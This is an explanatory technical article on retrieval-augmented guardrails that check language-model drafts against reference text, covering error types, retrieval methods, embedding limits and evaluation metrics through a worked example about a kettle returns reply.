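# Retrieval-augmented guardrails for large language model outputs

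## What these guardrails do and which errors they look for

A retrieval-augmented guardrail is software that looks up reference material and checks a large language model's output against it before the text reaches a reader. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently even when they are wrong, so companies that use them to answer customers or patients often check the output first. More generally, a guardrail is any component outside the model that inspects its input or output and can pass, flag, change or block it. *guardscope* (2026), a study of the controls around AI agents, describes guardrails as screening inputs and outputs "against content and safety policies". Its examples include classifiers that recognise unsafe text and tools that redact personal data. Such a classifier can work from the text alone, whereas a retrieval-augmented guardrail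 also needs reference material to compare the text with.

The draft is the model's text before the guardrail has approved it. The reference text is whatever the guardrail compares the draft with, and retrieval is the search that finds it in a larger collection.

Retrieval is better known for its use in retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, where a system searches a collection for passages relevant to the user's question and a model writes its answer from them. The same passages can then be used to check the answer. In a tutorial for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, NVIDIA builds a chatbot that does both. The model receives the retrieved passages as context, and a scoring model called AlignScore then tests whether the answer is consistent with them. A separate model, Llama Guard, screens the answer against a written list of unsafe categories. Retrieval can also be used only to check answers.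 In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took existing drafts from a hospital's records and retrieved similar past messages "not to improve generation, but to improve evaluation".

### A draft about a kettle

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant about a kettle with a damaged cord. The assistant retrieves the shop's returns policy and drafts a reply: the customer can return the kettle within 60 days, the shop pays the postage, and the kettle is safe to use with the damaged cord. The policy allows returns only within 30 days, requires a receipt, and contains nothing about postage. The kettle's safety sheet, which the assistant did not retrieve, forbids use with a damaged cord.

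The guardrail begins by splitting the draft into claims, statements that it can check one at a time. Each claim has to make sense alone, so "it is safe to use" becomes "the kettle is safe to use with a damaged cord". Splitting can introduce errors. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used a language model to split the summaries that Google places above its search results, and two people checked the output for 100 of them. Only 24 of 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the model had left out 273 facts from the summaries, and a guardrail can't check claims that were never extracted.

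Next, the guardrail fetches reference text for each claim: the returns policy for the claims about the 60 days and the postage, and the safety sheet for the claim about the cord. A guardrail that only reuses the passages the assistant wrote its answer from has just the returns policy, which doesn't mention cords.

The guardrail then compares each claim with the passages. It usually does this with an entailment model, which is trained to tell whether one text follows from another, or with a judge, a second language model instructed to look for errors. The comparison shows that the policy contradicts the 60-day claim, that nothing supports the claim about postage, and that the safety sheet contradicts the claim about the cord.

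The last step is to decide what happens to the draft. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the manual for a commercial guardrail, describes a simple method. The guardrail gives the draft one score for grounding in the source and another for relevance to the user's question, and the operator sets a minimum for each. If both minimums are 0.7, the guardrail blocks any draft that scores lower on either, unless the operator has set it only to report. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a score from 0 to 1 that loosely approximates the fraction of claims grounded in the supplied facts. The kettle draft would score close to 0. But if the sentence about the cord came after nine accurate sentences about the shop, the fraction would rise to about 0.9 with the dangerous advice still in the draft.

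### Types of error

The kettle draft contains four errors, each of a different type.

| The draft | The reference text | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Return within 60 days | Policy: 30 days | Contradiction |
| The shop pays the postage | Nothing on postage | Unsupported claim |
| No mention of a receipt | Policy: receipt required | Omission |
| Safe to use with a damaged cord | Safety sheet: do not use | Safety error (and a contradiction) |

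Unsupported claims can be much more common than contradictions. Xu and colleagues compared 98,020 claims from Google's summaries with the pages that the summaries cited. A cited page contradicted 2.7% of the claims. Another 7.0%, labeled "Omitted" in the study, did not appear on any cited page. The cited pages disagreed with each other about a further 1.4%. These rates are probably too high, because the researchers did not collect pages from social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the combined rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

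A claim that the document doesn't mention is unsupported, but it isn't necessarily false. A guardrail that changed the kettle draft to "the customer pays the postage" would replace one unsupported claim with another. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a system that made this mistake. Asked how much money a company raised in December 2018, the system answered that the company had raised none, but the retrieved text didn't mention fundraising.

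To catch omissions, the guardrail has to start from the policy and look for each requirement in the draft, because splitting the kettle draft into claims will never produce one about receipts. Judges that simply read both texts do badly at this. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one planted error, and measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact.

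Listing the facts in the consultation and then looking for each one in the note finds some omissions. According to *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of three commercial note-taking products, this method catches 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flags 2.7% of clean ones. Most omissions therefore go undetected, and Fox and colleagues report that omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors in three published audits.

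A safety error is text that could cause harm or that breaks a safety rule, whether or not it is true. The claim about the cord is both false and dangerous, but outputs often have only one of these properties. The 60-day claim is false and will cost somebody money, but a filter for dangerous content would not stop it. Instructions for disabling the kettle's automatic cut-off might be accurate and supported by a repair manual, so a check for factual support would let them through, even though the shop must not send them. Success at one task is therefore poor evidence of success at the other.

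### Supported and true

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) define a statement *s* as attributable to a passage *P* if an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The test does not check whether *P* is correct, and Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate measure. If the shop shortened its return period to 14 days last week and the old policy is still in the collection, a draft with "30 days" passes the test and misinforms the customer. The postage claim could fail the test and still be true, if the shop is paying for returns this month under an offer that the policy page does not mention.

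A claim can be right when the reader sees it and later fail a check against its source because the source has changed. In Xu and colleagues' data, only 48% of the claims in the "Climate" category matched the cited pages, far below the other categories. Most of these claims were weather forecasts, and the pages had changed between when Google wrote the summary and when the researchers saved them.

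Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, set the distinction out formally. Write $R \models c$ if the reference text $R$ gives enough evidence for the claim $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ if it contradicts $c$. A test of support flags an answer if, for at least one claim,

$$R \not\models c,$$

whereas a test of factual correctness flags it only if, for at least one claim,

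$$R \models \neg c \quad\text{or}\quad c \text{ is a specific factual claim and false.}$$

The tests disagree about an answer that adds something true to what the reference contains. This matters a good deal in practice. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 judged 300 answers to general-knowledge questions, of which a human annotator had found 147 to be correct. It wrongly flagged 144 of the 147 when its prompt was built around support, but only 40 when the prompt told it to flag only contradictions and false details. The gap was unusually large for this judge, and Claude Opus 4.7's results hardly changed between the prompts. The references were also short answers, which leave almost any elaboration without support.

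Valjakka and colleagues accept that when a system is supposed to answer from given documents, the right test may be whether those documents support the answer, rather than whether it is true. A shop, for example, has good reason to stop its assistant from promising postage terms that aren't in its policies, even if those terms happen to be correct this month. AWS's check applies this stricter standard and counts any new information in the draft as ungrounded.

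### Three kinds of reference text

The errors a guardrail can detect depend on what it compares the draft with. The most readily available material is the source the assistant used to write the draft, here the returns policy. Comparing the draft with this source requires no further search and shows whether the assistant departed from what it read, but not whether the source is out of date or the assistant should have read something else.

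Independently retrieved documents can do both. The safety sheet is one example, and a newer version of the policy or the consumer law that applies to the sale would be others. But the search may return a document about another kettle, or another country's law, and the guardrail may then flag a correct draft.

Precedents and rules, the remaining kind, work differently because they may contain no facts about the case. A precedent is a past case retrieved for its similarity to the present one, along with its human reply or label. An example is an earlier question about returning a toaster, with the staff member's answer. If staff usually mention the receipt, the precedent can help a judge notice that a draft leaves it out. It is weaker evidence of how many days the customer has to return the item, since the limit may have been different for the toaster. Chen and colleagues used precedents, giving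 their judge up to five earlier patient messages with the clinicians' replies. A rule states what drafts may or may not contain, for instance that the assistant must never describe a damaged electrical appliance as safe.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

To find a passage about returns among thousands of others, most of the systems described here need a measure of how alike two texts are. The usual one starts from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and the model that computes it has learned to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Chen and colleagues' model produced 768 numbers for each message. One can picture the list as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows then serves as the score:

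$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Two-dimensional embeddings are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the claim about 60 days has the embedding $(4,3)$, the returns policy $(3,4)$ and the safety sheet $(0,2)$. For the claim and the policy, the products sum to $4\times3+3\times4=24$ and both embeddings have length 5, so the cosine is $24/25=0.96$. For the claim and the safety sheet, the products sum to $4\times0+3\times2=6$ and the lengths are 5 and 2, so the cosine is $6/10=0.6$. The policy therefore ranks first. Doubling every number in an embedding would not change the score, because the cosine depends only on direction.

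A high similarity score means only that two texts are about similar things. "Return within 60 days" and "return within 30 days" differ by one number, so they would normally score high even though they contradict each other. Some systems still use the score to decide whether to accept an answer. The assistant in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026), for example, rejects its own answer if the average similarity to the retrieved passages falls below 0.5.

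### Measuring how well a check works

No general check for truth can be free of mistakes. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, define a guard as a computable function that takes a prompt and an output and either blocks or passes the output. They prove that, for a model able to produce any finite text, a guard that blocks everything forbidden and passes everything permitted exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. No such algorithm exists for truth in general. The theorem doesn't give a minimum average error rate, so the error rate of a particular guardrail has to be measured.

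In a hypothetical example, the shop's staff read 1,000 drafts, find errors in 100, and compare their findings with the guardrail's flags.

| | Draft has an error | Draft has no error |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail flags it | 70 | 90 |
| Guardrail passes it | 30 | 810 |

Recall is the share of real errors that the guardrail flags, $70/100=0.70$. Precision is the share of flags that point to a real error, $70/160\approx0.44$, so more than half the flags are false alarms. The false positive rate is the share of error-free drafts that the guardrail flags, $90/900=0.10$.

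Two further measures combine these. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}\approx0.54,$$

which is low whenever either of them is low. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of error-free drafts that pass, $(0.70+0.90)/2=0.80$. It exists because plain accuracy misleads when errors are rare. The guardrail handles 880 of the 1,000 drafts correctly, yet a guardrail that passed everything would score 900. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

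Precision and F1 also depend on how common errors are. If only 20 drafts in 1,000 had an error, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, the guardrail would flag 14 bad drafts and 98 good ones. Precision would drop to 0.125 and F1 to about 0.21, while balanced accuracy would stay at 0.80. For omissions in clinical notes, recall was 24.6% at a false positive rate of 2.7%, but a clinic would also need to know how common omissions are to estimate what share of the flags will be correct.

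Recall also depends on whether errors are counted by draft or by claim. If a guardrail catches the kettle reply's wrong claim about the damaged cord but misses those about the 60 days and the postage, its recall on that reply is 1 counted by draft and one third counted by claim.

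## Finding the reference text: collections, embedding models and ranking

A guardrail can catch the kettle draft's advice about the damaged cord only if the safety sheet is in its collection and the search returns the relevant part. Someone chooses the documents, and software splits them into passages. For each check, the guardrail forms a query, removes passages that can't apply, ranks the rest and keeps a few. A mistake at any of these steps can lead the guardrail to compare a claim with the wrong text.

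### Collections and passages

If the collection holds only the shop's own policies, no search will find the safety sheet. But adding documents can make the right passage harder to find, because a collection with the manual for every kettle on the market contains many similar passages.

Most documents are too long to use whole. A single embedding of a 40-page manual would have to represent every topic in it, and a judge would have to read all 40 pages to check one claim. Software instead cuts documents into passages and embeds each one separately. A cut in the wrong place can separate a rule from its exception. If one passage ends with "customers can return goods within 30 days" and the next begins with "this does not apply to sale items", a guardrail that retrieves only the first passage will approve an answer that wrongly says a sale item can be returned within 30 days.

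Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity*, compared 36 ways of splitting documents into passages, across six subjects and five embedding models. For each question they retrieved five passages, and a language model graded how well each one supported a reference answer. Groups of two paragraphs, each sharing a paragraph with the next group, did best overall. They scored 0.459 on nDCG@5, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards useful passages near the top of the list. Passages with a fixed number of characters scored below 0.244, but they were only 100 characters long, about one sentence, so part of the gap probably comes from their length rather than from where the documents were split.

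Bennani and Moslonka (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, varied passage length from 50 to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had a language model answer questions from the retrieved text. Cutting between sentences worked as well as grouping sentences by meaning, and better than cutting after a fixed number of tokens. They recommend passages of 150 to 300 tokens. Overlapping neighbouring passages by 20% had no measurable benefit and produced 25% more passages to store. Shaukat and colleagues' best method uses overlap, but they didn't test the same groups without it. Both teams studied search for answering questions. For checking outputs, keeping a rule and its exceptions in one passage is probably worthwhile, even if that makes the passage longer.

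### Queries and filters

The guardrail can search with the user's question, the whole draft or a single claim. Searching with the question "Can I return a kettle with a damaged cord?" should retrieve the returns policy, including the receipt requirement that the draft left out. The whole draft is a poor query if it covers several topics, because one embedding has to represent them all. A single claim is the most specific query and suits a guardrail that checks claims one at a time.

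But some claims need several passages, and one search may not find them all. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, give the example "The founder of Acme was born in France". Checking it takes one passage that names Mira as the founder, another that gives Mira's birthplace as Alder, and a third that places Alder in France. The third passage shares only the word "France" with the claim, so a search using the claim may miss it.

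The wording of a query can also mislead an embedding model. In tests reported in *ELITE* (2025), all but one of the models ranked irrelevant text that copied the query's sentence structure above relevant text that did not. The exception was a model that embeds queries differently from answers.

Metadata labels such as product, country and date let the guardrail discard passages before it ranks the rest. For example, two kettles' safety sheets may differ by one digit in the model number. A filter on model number will separate them, while similarity scores can easily fail to reflect the difference. However, if the right passage has a wrong label, the filter removes it and later steps cannot recover it.

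### Keyword search and embedding search

The standard method of keyword search is BM25. It scores a passage $d$ for a query $q$ by adding up a contribution from each query word $t$:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, $|d|$ is the passage's length and $L$ is the average length. $\text{IDF}(t)$ is larger for rarer words, so in a shop's documents "cord" counts for more than "return". The constant $k_1$ controls how quickly repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and $b$ controls the penalty for long passages. BM25 is good at finding names and model numbers. But if the safety sheet has "power lead" where the claim has "cord", that word adds nothing to the score.

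Embedding search ranks passages by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the query's. It can match "cord" with "power lead", but it can miss passages that keyword search finds. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short descriptions of people's tastes. Each query asks who likes a particular thing, and two descriptions are correct. The embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct descriptions in their top 100, while BM25, a keyword method, came close to a perfect score. In a version with 46 descriptions, replacing the items with synonyms reduced BM25's score by more than 89% and that of the embedding model Qwen3 by 38.9%.

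Weller and colleagues also proved a limit on what embeddings of a given size can do. Suppose a collection has $n$ documents and, for every possible set of $k$ of them, some query ranks exactly those $k$ above all the others, with a gap of at least $2\gamma$ in similarity. Then the number of dimensions $d$ must satisfy

$$d\ \ge\ \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}.$$

The proof shows that queries for different sets must lie at least $2\gamma$ apart, and a space with $d$ dimensions can hold only a limited number of such queries. With $\gamma=0.1$ and a million documents, the lower bound is 52 dimensions for sets of 10 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Embeddings commonly have between several hundred and about 4,000 dimensions, far more than the lower bound for a guardrail that retrieves ten passages.

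Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) reached a more encouraging result in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* They proved that on the order of $k\log(n/k)$ dimensions are necessary and sufficient for the largest possible gap, up to a constant factor, so the number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the collection.

A shortage of dimensions does not explain the models' poor results on LIMIT either. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the numbers in the embeddings directly, without a language model, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 descriptions. Yet the best embedding model ranked fewer than 60% of the correct descriptions in its top two. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports similar shortfalls on realistic benchmarks and proves that learning to embed queries can be computationally hard even when good embeddings exist.

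Some systems store several embeddings per passage, often one for each token. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs ranking problems that need exponentially large single embeddings but only polynomial-size sets of embeddings. On LIMIT, the multi-vector model did much better than the single-vector ones but was still far from solving the test. For most guardrails, the simpler remedy is to run keyword search and embedding search together.

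### Fusion, reranking and the final selection

The two searches produce scores on different scales. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, whereas a BM25 score has no fixed maximum, so adding them directly could let keyword search dominate. Reciprocal-rank fusion avoids this by using only each passage's position in the lists:

$$\text{score}(d)=\sum_{\text{lists containing }d}\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}(d)}$$

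Suppose the guardrail searches for "the kettle is safe to use with a damaged cord", and the two methods rank three passages as follows.

| Passage | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety sheet: do not use the kettle if the power lead is frayed | 3 | 1 | 1/63 + 1/61 ≈ 0.0323 |
| Manual: wind the cord under the kettle's base | 1 | 4 | 1/61 + 1/64 ≈ 0.0320 |
| Returns policy: goods damaged in transit | 2 | not listed | 1/62 ≈ 0.0161 |

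The safety sheet comes first, although keyword search alone would have put it third. The formula gives a large advantage to passages that appear in both lists. A passage ranked 40th in both lists scores $2/100=0.020$, while a passage ranked first in one and missing from the other scores only $1/61\approx0.016$. This is a drawback when only one method can find the right passage.

A reranker can correct the order. It is usually a cross-encoder, a model that reads the claim and a passage together and scores the passage's relevance. Unlike an embedding model, which processes each passage in advance without the claim, a cross-encoder has to run again for every pair. This makes it too slow for millions of passages but practical for a shortlist. Pavlíček and colleagues rerank up to 40 candidates this way. Large language models can also rerank, and they do well on LIMIT. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all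 1,000 queries correctly when given them at once with all 46 descriptions.

Finally, the guardrail keeps either the top $k$ passages or every passage above a relevance cut-off. The cut-off only determines which reference text is used, not whether the draft passes. Keeping the top $k$ always returns something, even when the collection contains nothing about the claim. A cut-off can return nothing, which is a useful sign that the collection may not cover the claim, but the operator has to set it separately for each model because score distributions differ between models.

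Keeping more retrieved text can make answers worse. In Bennani and Moslonka's experiments, answer quality held steady up to about 2,500 tokens of retrieved text and was 4–5% lower at 10,000. The model also reported that the text didn't contain the answer less often, for about 30% of questions at 500 tokens but only 11% at 10,000.

### Choosing an embedding model

Embedding models handle negation and numbers badly, but this can help a guardrail find the passage that contradicts a claim. To check "return within 60 days", the guardrail needs the passage that gives 30 days, and to check "safe to use", it needs the one that forbids use. A model that gives the claim and the passage similar embeddings helps the search, as long as the comparison step notices the difference. But when the collection contains passages that differ only in a number or a "not", such as a list of faults that the warranty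 covers and another of faults that it doesn't, the search can return the wrong one.

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, measured how well models tell such passages apart. Each test item has two documents that differ by a negation and two queries, each matching one of the documents. A model gets credit only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, so guessing would score 25%. The widely used embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 8.1%, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large 22.6%. Scores fall below chance because a model that ignores the negation puts the same document first for both queries, and so gets one of them wrong every time. The best embedding model, GritLM-7B, reached 39.0%.

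Models that read the query and document together did much better. The best cross-encoder scored 65.2%, and the language model o3-mini scored 77.3%. When negation matters, a good reranker may therefore help more than a different embedding model. Training one embedding model on negation raised its score from 11.1% to 50.1% but made it worse at ordinary searches. Stopping the training at a point that balanced the two tasks still gave a score of 48.9% and preserved much more of the model's ordinary ranking ability.

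*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 13 embedding models handle numbers, using questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each model had to place the question closer to an answer with a 20% stake than to one with a 5% stake. Average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models did best on decimals such as 0.8 and no better than chance on four-digit numbers.

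Although the questions were about finance, training on financial text didn't solve the problem. With whole numbers up to 999, two finance-trained models scored 53.4% and 51.7%, while the general model Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 53.7%. Specialised training could still help a model connect technical terms, but this test doesn't measure that. *NumColBERT* (2026) addresses the problem more directly by adding exercises with numbers to the training of a multi-vector model, without changing its search procedure.

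Passage length also limits the choice of embedding model. Every model has a maximum input length, and software often drops the text beyond it without warning, so a long passage can lose its last sentences. A larger model doesn't make up for splitting documents badly. In Shaukat and colleagues' comparison, larger models scored higher but were still sensitive to how the documents were split.

Public benchmarks are weak predictors of how well an embedding model will do on a particular collection. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that standard benchmarks contain little that would expose problems with negation. A model may also have been trained on the benchmark, so Pavlíček and colleagues chose a version of their embedding model trained without one of their test sets.

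A better test uses the operator's own claims. Staff mark the passages that settle each claim, and the operator counts how often the search delivers all of them. Pavlíček and colleagues define this for a claim $i$ as

$$C_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } A\subseteq P_i \text{ for some } A\in\mathcal{A}_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $P_i$ is the set of delivered passages and $\mathcal{A}_i$ lists the alternative sets that would be enough. Two of the three passages about Acme's founder would therefore count as a failure.

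### Search failures and verdict failures

A verdict can be wrong because the search missed the evidence or because the judge used it incorrectly. To separate these causes, Pavlíček and colleagues traced the evidence for 293 claims from the collection to the verdict. The claims came from FEVER (100 statements derived from Wikipedia), its adversarial successor FEVER 2.0 (93) and AVeriTeC (100 real-world claims with evidence from the web). A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether the retrieved passages supported a claim, refuted it, gave conflicting evidence, or did not contain enough information.

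The system processed each claim twice, once with a small evidence store and once with a full one. The small stores held only evidence that human annotators had selected: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and one to ten question–answer pairs for each AVeriTeC claim. The full stores held 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and 72,768 archived web documents.

Evidence was easy to find in the small stores. One hybrid search, which combined BM25 with embeddings and then reranked the results, retrieved complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong. Of these errors, 62 were on claims with evidence, and the judge had all the evidence in 56 of those 62 cases.

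Many of the errors were abstentions. The system answered "not enough information" for 33 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, despite having complete evidence. The judge abstained on 15 of them. For example, when a film was described as science fiction, it did not treat this as refuting the claim that the film is horror. For the other 18, the judge gave a definite verdict, but the software's validation rules overturned it. One rule required extra proof for claims about what somebody had said, and it also applied to "35% of revenue goes to states" because it mistook "states" for a verb. Validation cut accuracy on AVeriTeC from 71% to 65%, slightly below the 66% that a system would get by calling every claim refuted. However, balanced accuracy was 57.6%, compared with 25% for that trivial system.

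Other judges had similar trouble. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models from eight families identical passages for each claim. Of the 215 claims with a definite answer, between 17 and 82 ended as "not enough information", depending on the judge, and the 9-billion-parameter model had the fewest. Across all ten judges there were 476 such abstentions, of which 391 came from the judges and 85 from the validation rules. The rules removed a correct verdict 57 times and produced one 22 times. The researchers didn't check in this experiment that the passages contained complete evidence, so some abstentions may have been justified.

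With the full stores, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points.

| Claims | Accuracy, small store | Accuracy, full store | Complete evidence reached the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81.0% | 62.0% | 65, then 54, of 66 claims |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74.2% | 57.0% | 62, then 55, of 62 claims |
| AVeriTeC | 65.0% | 36.0% | Not comparable |

Nearly all the loss on the Wikipedia claims was on those whose correct label was "not enough information", where correct verdicts fell from 24 to 6 of 34 on FEVER and from 25 to 8 of 31 on FEVER 2.0. Among the claims with evidence, the number of correct verdicts hardly changed, from 57 to 56 on FEVER and from 44 to 45 on FEVER 2.0, so the missing evidence does not explain the fall. The small stores mostly contained nothing on the subjects of the "not enough information" claims, but Wikipedia has pages on them, and the judge now gave definite verdicts. Pavlíček and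 colleagues didn't check whether the retrieved text justified any of those verdicts. If it didn't, a guardrail with a large collection could similarly pass the kettle draft's unsupported claim about postage because it had found some text about postage.

The AVeriTeC result is harder to interpret because the full stores replaced the annotators' written answers with raw web pages. The archive also lacked at least one cited page for 60 of the 99 claims that had any, and the search returned all the cited pages for only six claims.

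More elaborate searching did not recover the lost accuracy. In one procedure, the model judged whether the evidence was sufficient, and the search was repeated if it was not. Another procedure used a planned list of questions, and in a third an agent chose its own searches. With the small stores, these procedures used two to nine times as many model calls as a single search and gained nothing. With the full stores, the sufficiency check gained one to four points in a test that reduced random variation between runs. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent used almost nine calls per claim and scored 1.5 points lower than the single search, with a 95% interval from −5.2 to +2.1.

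Small differences between the methods mean little here. When the researchers repeated the single search on the full stores, 32 of the 293 verdicts changed, although the judge had received an identical request for all but one claim. They had also used the 293 claims while developing the system, and only one fairly small model controlled the searches. A larger model might plan them better. Still, before adding more searches, an operator can find which step needs repair by recording which passages the judge received, its verdict and what the software did with that verdict.

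### Outdated, missing and conflicting documents

An outdated policy and its replacement will have nearly identical embeddings, so the search may return either. The simplest fix is to delete the old policy, but that policy may still apply to orders placed before the change. In that case, each version needs a start and end date, and the guardrail has to filter versions by the order date.

Missing documents are harder to notice, because a top-$k$ search returns the nearest passages it has, even if none are relevant. A relevance cut-off helps. Operators can also log the claims for which the guardrail found no evidence and use them to decide which documents to add.

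When documents conflict, the result can depend on which of them the search returns. The shop can rank its sources in advance, for instance by giving the manufacturer's safety sheet priority over a marketing page. Otherwise the judge needs the conflicting documents, with their dates and origins, and may still miss the conflict. In Pavlíček and colleagues' small-store test, the single search did not lead to a correct verdict on any of the six claims with conflicting evidence. Anyone who can add documents to the collection can also corrupt the check by planting text that supports a false claim.

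Every update can change what the search returns for claims it used to handle well. Pavlíček and colleagues suggest remeasuring retrieval and verdicts on a fixed set of claims after each update, but did not test this.

### Keeping the exact source

To check whether the assistant departed from what it read, the guardrail needs the same passages the assistant read. A second search may return different passages, because the query is now a claim instead of the user's question or because the collection has changed. The guardrail might then flag a draft that is faithful to its source.

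Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) avoid a second search in CuratorKIT, a software library for preparing training data. The library stores the source passage with each answer a model generates from it, and later gives the judge that same passage. They argue that searching again introduces errors at the point where the check most needs reliable evidence.

Using the stored source instead of a re-retrieved one has a small measured benefit. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026) compares the two on 3,507 examples from the dialogue dataset FaithDial. With the stored source, F1 rose from 0.573 to 0.594 for a judge with 27 billion parameters and from 0.590 to 0.614 for one with 35 billion. A 14-billion-parameter judge scored slightly higher with the re-retrieved source (0.514) than with the stored one (0.494).

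A guardrail that also checks whether the draft is true needs a fresh search, and running both checks helps locate the source of an error. If the draft agrees with the stored policy but contradicts the current one, the assistant copied its source correctly and the shop needs to update its collection.

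## Similarity thresholds as a test for errors

Comparing embeddings takes less computation than other ways of checking a draft against its reference text. The guardrail embeds the draft, computes its cosine similarity with the retrieved passages, and rejects the draft if the score falls below a cut-off. The passages already have embeddings from the search, so each check requires only one new embedding. This cut-off applies to the draft and is separate from any relevance cut-off used to select passages during the search.

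The guardrail can score the whole draft or one sentence at a time. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024) describes a sentence version. For each answer sentence $a_i$, it finds the most similar source sentence $c_j$,

$$S_{\max}(a_i)=\max_j \text{Sim}(a_i,c_j),$$

and then averages over the answer. It also picks out the sentence with the lowest score as a possible error. If the guardrail has only the returns policy, the lowest-scoring sentence in the kettle draft will probably be the one about the damaged cord, because the policy doesn't discuss using the kettle. But if the guardrail also has the safety sheet, that sentence will score high. The sheet is about using a kettle with a damaged cord, and the score doesn't register that it forbids what the draft allows.

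### The railway assistant's two cut-offs

The assistant in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* answers engineers' questions about European train-control specifications. Its guardrail first averages the similarity between the question and the retrieved passages, and rejects the question if the average is below 0.3. After the model writes an answer, the guardrail averages the similarity between the answer and the same passages, and rejects the answer if the average is below 0.5. If either is rejected, the user sees a standard message instead of an answer.

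The guardrail is mainly meant to keep the assistant to railway subjects, but the developers also expected the second cut-off to help stop made-up answers and faulty reasoning. They chose both cut-offs after a testing phase. They don't report how many wrong answers the guardrail stops. Testers of the first release complained that the standard message appeared unnecessarily. This improved in the second release, after the developers added keyword search and rewrote the model's instructions. In the third release, testers still gave 15% of responses the lowest of four ratings.

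Averaging can cause needless rejections. The assistant usually retrieves three passages. Suppose an answer has a similarity of 0.8 with the passage it came from and 0.3 with each of two irrelevant ones. The average is 0.47, so the guardrail rejects the answer. A guardrail that used the highest similarity would have accepted it.

### Why 60 days and 30 days score almost alike

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the claim about 60 days had the embedding $(4,3)$ and scored 0.96 against the returns policy. The correct claim might have the embedding $(3.9,3.1)$ and score 0.97. A cut-off between the two scores would separate these claims, but a correct reply in different words, such as "you have a month to send it back", might score only 0.85. Any cut-off low enough to accept that reply would also accept the claim about 60 days.

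Embedding models represent quantities badly. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 models on short phrases such as "5 meters". Two widely used models placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", probably because "2.5" and "7.5" look alike. On the task of identifying which of two measurements was nearer to a third, the models averaged 68% accuracy and the best reached 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

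Reweighting the embedding dimensions didn't help much. Opitz and Michail fitted a regression that could emphasise whichever dimensions carried information about size, but average accuracy on held-out data rose only from 66.9% to 68.4%. The phrases they tested contained almost nothing except the measurement. Deng and colleagues found accuracy close to chance on full sentences, where the number is a smaller part of the text.

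*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) traces the problem to how embedding models learn. Training moves the embeddings of texts closer together if the texts share a subject and vocabulary, whether or not they are true. "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both plausible answers to a question about Australia's capital, so their embeddings end up close together.

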